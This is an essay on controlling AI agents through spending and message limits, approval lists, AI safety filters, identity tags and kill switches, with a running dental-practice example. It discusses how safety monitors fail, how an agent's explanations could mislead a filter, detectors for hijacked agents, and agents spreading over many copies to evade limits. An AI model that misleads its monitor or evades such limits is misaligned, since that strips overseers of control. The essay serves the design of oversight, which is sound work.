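Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to buy supplies. The gatekeeper lets the agent spend up to $200 per item and $1,000 a day, send up to 20 emails a day, and buy only from 12 approved sellers.

One evening the agent orders an $80 printer cartridge. The order goes through, but the shop's confirmation page fails to load, so the agent concludes that the order failed and tries again every ten seconds, emailing the shop after each attempt to ask what happened. Every order is below the item limit and goes to an approved seller. After 12 orders the agent has spent $960, so the daily limit stops the 13th, two minutes after the first. The emails continue until the message limit stops the 21st. The practice has 11 unwanted cartridges, worth $880. Without limits, the agent would have ordered 2,880 cartridges in eight hours, for $230,400.

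The daily limit works only if the gatekeeper counts each order when the agent sends it, as brokers must. A gatekeeper that counted only confirmed purchases would have counted none, because the confirmations never arrived. The gatekeeper should also suspend the agent when it reaches the limit, or the agent may buy another 12 cartridges after midnight. A duplicate check would work even better because it would hold the second order, though it would sometimes also hold a genuine repeat order.

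Suppose the agent receives an email that seems to come from the practice's paper supplier, asking it to pay a $190 invoice into a new bank account. The amount is ordinary and the supplier is on the approved list, so the payment goes through if the list contains only names. If the list also contains account numbers, the gatekeeper refuses the payment.

A dishonest employee of an approved supplier is harder to stop. If the employee sends invoices with the usual bank details for paper that nobody ordered, the payments pass all four limits. The daily limit allows five such invoices, totaling $950, so the practice could lose $4,750 in a working week.

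| Limit | Looping order | Invoice with a new account | False invoice from a real supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per item | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| $1,000 a day | Stops the 13th order | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| 20 emails a day | Stops the 21st email | No effect | No effect |
| Approved sellers | No effect | Stops it if the list includes accounts | No effect |

The practice could catch the false invoices by requiring each one to match an order and a delivery note, as many accounts departments do. Staff would then compare records instead of judging whether the supplier is honest. This check would not help if the supplier delivered poor-quality paper, and most threats or lies have no such records to compare against.

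### The arithmetic of judging meaning

For those cases the gatekeeper needs a filter that classifies actions by their meaning, which today is usually another AI model. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

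At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 336 hours to review them all. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be correct. Security engineers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well software can detect intruders.

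Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's filter, which works in two stages. A fast stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders what the fast one flagged. The table applies those rates to the same million actions:

| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Claude Code, fast stage alone | 93 | 7 | 84,992 | 910 |
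| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 48 |

The slower stage removes 81,000 false alarms but lets through about 10 actions that would otherwise have been caught, which is a good trade for most users. The share of missed actions is uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from programming work, and a filter for scam emails might do better or worse.

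Detectors meant to catch hijacked agents, meaning agents that have started following an attacker's instructions, have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that scored well on a standard measure of accuracy but produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack. If only 0.1% of sessions were under attack, 4 alerts in 1,000 would be correct. At the 2% rate, more than half the alerts from a simpler detector, based on how often words appear, were correct. The results also depended on which harmless sessions the researchers included, so a supplier could make a detector look better by testing it on easy ones.

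A gatekeeper can reduce false alarms by applying fixed rules first. If those rules could safely clear 90% of harmless actions, the assumed filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,999, for the same 95 catches. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions, gives some support for this order. Its fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, while its strictest setting, with an AI classifier checking everything, blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of those 18 blocks, and its developers had trained it to find malicious text instead of malicious actions. A test with 50 actions can't show that the fixed rules are never wrong, but the difference is large.

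The harm done by each false alarm matters as much as the number of false alarms. When Claude Code's filter blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so most mistakes lead to only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. Counting refusals is a sensible way to decide when to suspend an agent, because at a 1% false alarm rate an honest agent would get three in a row only about once in a million tries, if the alarms are independent. They may not be independent for an agent that writes to debtors or tests computer security, since its ordinary work may look suspicious all day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related case for "waiting-time" policies, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

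The filter also has to be hard for the agent to mislead. Anthropic found that an agent's explanations could mislead the filter, so it gives the filter only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Brokers' checks had the same advantage, because an order has no field where a trader could argue that the limit should not apply.

### Asking a person instead

People do badly when they have to approve many small actions, so human approval is not necessarily safer than a filter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared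 early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that these facts probably don't explain all of it. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. People apparently pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. For the dental practice, this suggests asking the manager to approve the budget, the list of sellers and any purchase outside them, but not every box of gloves.

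### What an agent's tag should contain

A gatekeeper that refuses an action needs to know which agent attempted it, and an investigator may need to know why the agent did so. A trading firm can give an algorithm a code and keep using it, because the program usually changes little from week to week. But an agent consists of a model, written instructions and tools, and three different companies may change them on the same day.

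One solution is to identify the agent's exact configuration. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, Erik P proposes a rule of "no credential, no action". The credential would depend on a digital fingerprint of the model, the software around it, its tools and its settings, so a change to any of them would invalidate it. This would prevent someone from getting approval for a harmless agent and then giving it a bank account. But if an agent used 20 tools and each changed at random about once a month, at least one would change on roughly half of all days, and the agent would then need a new credential. The issuer would soon automate the approvals, and few people would review them.

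*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common system for logging in to websites, is less strict. It requires the core identity fields to include the agent's type, model and provider and a unique number for the running copy, but only recommends including the model's version. This is a weakness because a new version can behave differently under the same name.

A tag could also include the agent's purpose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents tell websites who they represent, what they intend to do and how many requests they expect to make. It recommends signing this information to prevent forgery, but a fraudster could still sign a false declaration of "personal use".

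*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates three things that these schemes tend to combine: linking an agent to a real person or company, certifying facts such as which tools it can use, and identifying a single running copy. Separating them makes frequent changes to an agent easier to handle. The tag on each action could contain only the responsible company, a code for the user, the number of the running copy and an expiry time. The company would keep a dated record of the model, instructions and tools behind each copy, which an investigator could request. EU trading codes work in much the same way. The record should be hard to alter, and JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) likewise calls for tamper-evident records of what agents do.

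Spending and message limits should apply to the user, not to each copy of an agent. AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* notes that an agent can run as many copies in parallel. If the dental practice started 100 copies, each with its own $1,000 daily limit, they could together spend $100,000 a day. A host can keep one running total for all the copies it runs. If the user spreads them over several hosts, only the bank can track total spending, and probably nobody can track total emails. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* reports that operators of unwanted bots already avoid limits this way, by changing the bots' names and spreading requests over many internet addresses.

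### Stopping an agent

To stop a trading program, a firm cancels its orders and disconnects it from the exchanges. An agent may have a password for a shop, a payment card and a key to the company's files, and someone has to revoke each one. meelod argues that a real shutdown plan requires knowing where the agent is running, which tools and credentials it has, what it has already changed and which other systems need freezing. Few owners will be able to work this out during an emergency, so the host should keep an up-to-date record of it.

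Withdrawing a password may not end a session that is already open, and a copy of the agent on another computer may have saved the same key. Short-lived credentials reduce both problems. If a key expires after an hour and only the host can renew it, a copy nobody knows about loses access within an hour. An agent making one request a second could still send 3,600 in that time, so an immediate stop is still needed.

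Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. Suppose the dental practice's agent is moving 400 appointments to a new calendar, deleting each old entry as it goes. If the manager stops it after 250, neither calendar is complete, and a receptionist who looks at only one will double-book patients. It would be safer for the agent to copy all 400, let someone compare the calendars, and only then delete the old entries. Where that order is impossible, the host should log each step so that a person can finish the job or reverse it. Scheduled emails and goods already on a lorry need separate action, because turning off the model does not cancel the emails or bring back the goods.

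The user should always be able to stop their own agent, and a host should be able to stop any agent it runs. A bank or website can refuse an agent's actions but usually cannot shut it down. It is less clear who should be able to stop all the agents that use a faulty model. India's exchanges can halt one algorithm at every broker because its orders share an identifier. A similar halt for a popular AI model might interrupt a million unrelated tasks. A regulator could do less damage by telling hosts to block one kind of action, such as payments, and let the agents continue with the rest. Hosts would also need a way to verify such an instruction, or someone could forge one to shut down other people's businesses.

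The Bank of England is researching kill switches for AI and wants updated global rules on trading agents, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Its task is easier than that of a regulator overseeing AI agents in general, because share-trading agents already depend on brokers, who can carry out an order to stop them.

### Zittrain's three proposals

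In an interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor compared agents with the trading programs of the 2010 flash crash. He proposed a duty of loyalty, a limit on the number of steps an agent can take, and labels for agents.

The duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's lawful interests ahead of its own. It would forbid a shopping agent from choosing a worse product because the seller pays a commission. Spending limits cannot detect this conflict, since the worse product may cost the same. The duty does much less to protect other people. Zittrain imagines someone paying $500 for an agent to harass an enemy wherever that person appears online. That agent would be doing what its user wanted, so the victim's protection has to come from other law or from the gatekeepers.

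The proposed limit on steps is based on the way the internet handles data. Each packet has a "time to live", a maximum number of hops between routers, and routers discard packets that reach this maximum so that misdirected ones don't circulate forever. An agent would likewise pause after a set number of steps until a person restarted it. The limit would also stop an agent whose owner had lost interest in it, even if the owner had paid for ten years of computing in advance.

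The proposal works well against loops. If each cartridge order took four steps, a limit of 40 would stop the dental practice's agent after ten orders. But steps are a poor measure of harm, because an agent can empty a bank account in one step and may need thousands for legitimate research. An agent could also start ten new agents with full allowances, unless they had to share its remaining steps. And routers enforce the limit on every packet, but no one has to count an agent's steps.

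Zittrain's labels would work like licence plates, showing that an agent was acting and giving a way to reach whoever was responsible without revealing that person's name to everyone. To encourage people to use them, he suggests capping the liability of those who do. Websites could then treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion. At a later workshop he helped to organise at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, participants were still considering whether agents should have such plates and how much anonymity to allow.

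A cap on liability is a risky reward. If the cap were $100,000 and an agent could cause $1 million of damage, its operator would have less reason to prevent the other $900,000. Honest operators might accept the cap, but a scammer who expects never to pay damages gains nothing from it. It would be better to offer the cap only to operators who also stay within set limits and can stop their agents. Brokers got no cap in return for identifying their orders, because they could not trade otherwise.

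### Limits that a computer can prove

Some researchers want to replace judgement with mathematical proof. Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a system for financial agents based on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It would work in four steps:

1. A compliance officer writes a rule in ordinary English.
2. An AI model translates the rule into Lean.
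3. When the agent proposes a trade, the system turns the claim that the trade obeys the rules into a mathematical statement.
4. The trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that are "reasonably designed", not perfect, and its phrase "direct and exclusive control" concerns who may change the settings. The phrase therefore doesn't support Rashie's argument that a filter which blocks 99.9% of bad trades cannot satisfy the rule. Rashie also presents the design without experiments, and takes the speed estimate of five microseconds per check from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions.

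The weak point is the translation of written rules into Lean. One of Rashie's examples is a rule against trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Suppose a firm starts the day with $10 million and the agent makes ten trades, each for exactly 10% of what remains. Lean could prove that every trade obeys the rule as written, but together the trades use about $6.5 million. If the compliance officer meant 10% for the whole day, Lean would have checked the wrong rule. Rashie accepts that an attacker might exploit a mistranslation and that Lean would then approve the violation. A wrong figure for the available capital would be just as damaging, as Citigroup's missing price feed was in 2022.

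For a single limit, comparing two numbers works as well as a proof. Proof is more useful when a firm has hundreds of rules that might conflict. Amazon has used Lean to prove that in Cedar, a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, whatever order they are read in. A gatekeeper could use the same method to prove that no combination of an agent's permissions lets it pay an unapproved seller, but not to prove that an approved seller is honest.

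*The Blueprint Already Exists*, by ssavitt, makes the broader claim that market rules fit agents with a precision that is "not metaphorical". One example is best execution, a broker's duty to seek the best available terms for a client. The essay proposes that firms record the circumstances of an agent's decision, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice. Such records would help investigators, but the rule does not fit agents exactly, because an examiner can compare a share trade with prices on other exchanges at that moment but has no similar benchmark for a decision on a loan.

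### When every agent keeps to its limits

Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs drove a used book to about $2.4 million. One program apparently set its price 1% below the other's. The second added about 30% to the first one's price, perhaps because its owner had no copy and planned to buy one from the competitor after making a sale. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.3) in every round. Starting from $20, the price would pass $2.4 million after 47 rounds.

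A limit on each price change would have had no effect unless it was below 30%, and even then it would only have slowed the rise. A fixed ceiling would have worked. If Amazon had held any listing priced above ten times the book's original price, the programs would have reached the ceiling in about ten rounds. An exchange's static price limit catches slow movements in the same way.

Harm can also come from many agents doing the same harmless thing. Suppose 50,000 purchasing agents read a false report that a manufacturer will stop making a cartridge. Each orders two, for $160, and sends the manufacturer one polite email. Every agent is well within the dental practice's limits, but together they buy 100,000 cartridges for $8 million and send 50,000 emails to an office that may have three people to answer them. Shops run out, and customers with empty printers have to wait. This can happen even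 if the agents haven't learned to collude, as some trading programs have in simulations.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a much larger fictional failure, in which cloud companies' agents mistake a rush of new customers for an attack and lock them out. Companies then switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power companies' agents to impose blackouts. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is. But its agents work in different industries and no single body can halt them all, a problem that stock markets mostly avoid.

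The essay suggests that AI companies test how different models behave together and publish the results. Such tests could find simple problems like the booksellers' before release, though no test can include every program an agent will later meet. Gatekeepers would still need limits on totals. The manufacturer's email provider could slow the messages, and shops could ration the cartridge, because they receive the combined demand. A host that ran 20,000 of the agents could notice them all ordering the same thing and delay some of the orders at random. Varying the time between decisions made crashes much rarer in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

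A host would have to distinguish a panic from an ordinary surge, such as the first hour of concert ticket sales, without knowing anything about agents at other companies. Hosts could share counts of orders for each product without naming customers. They would also need to agree in advance on who may slow the orders down, since a host that acts alone puts its own customers behind those of other hosts.
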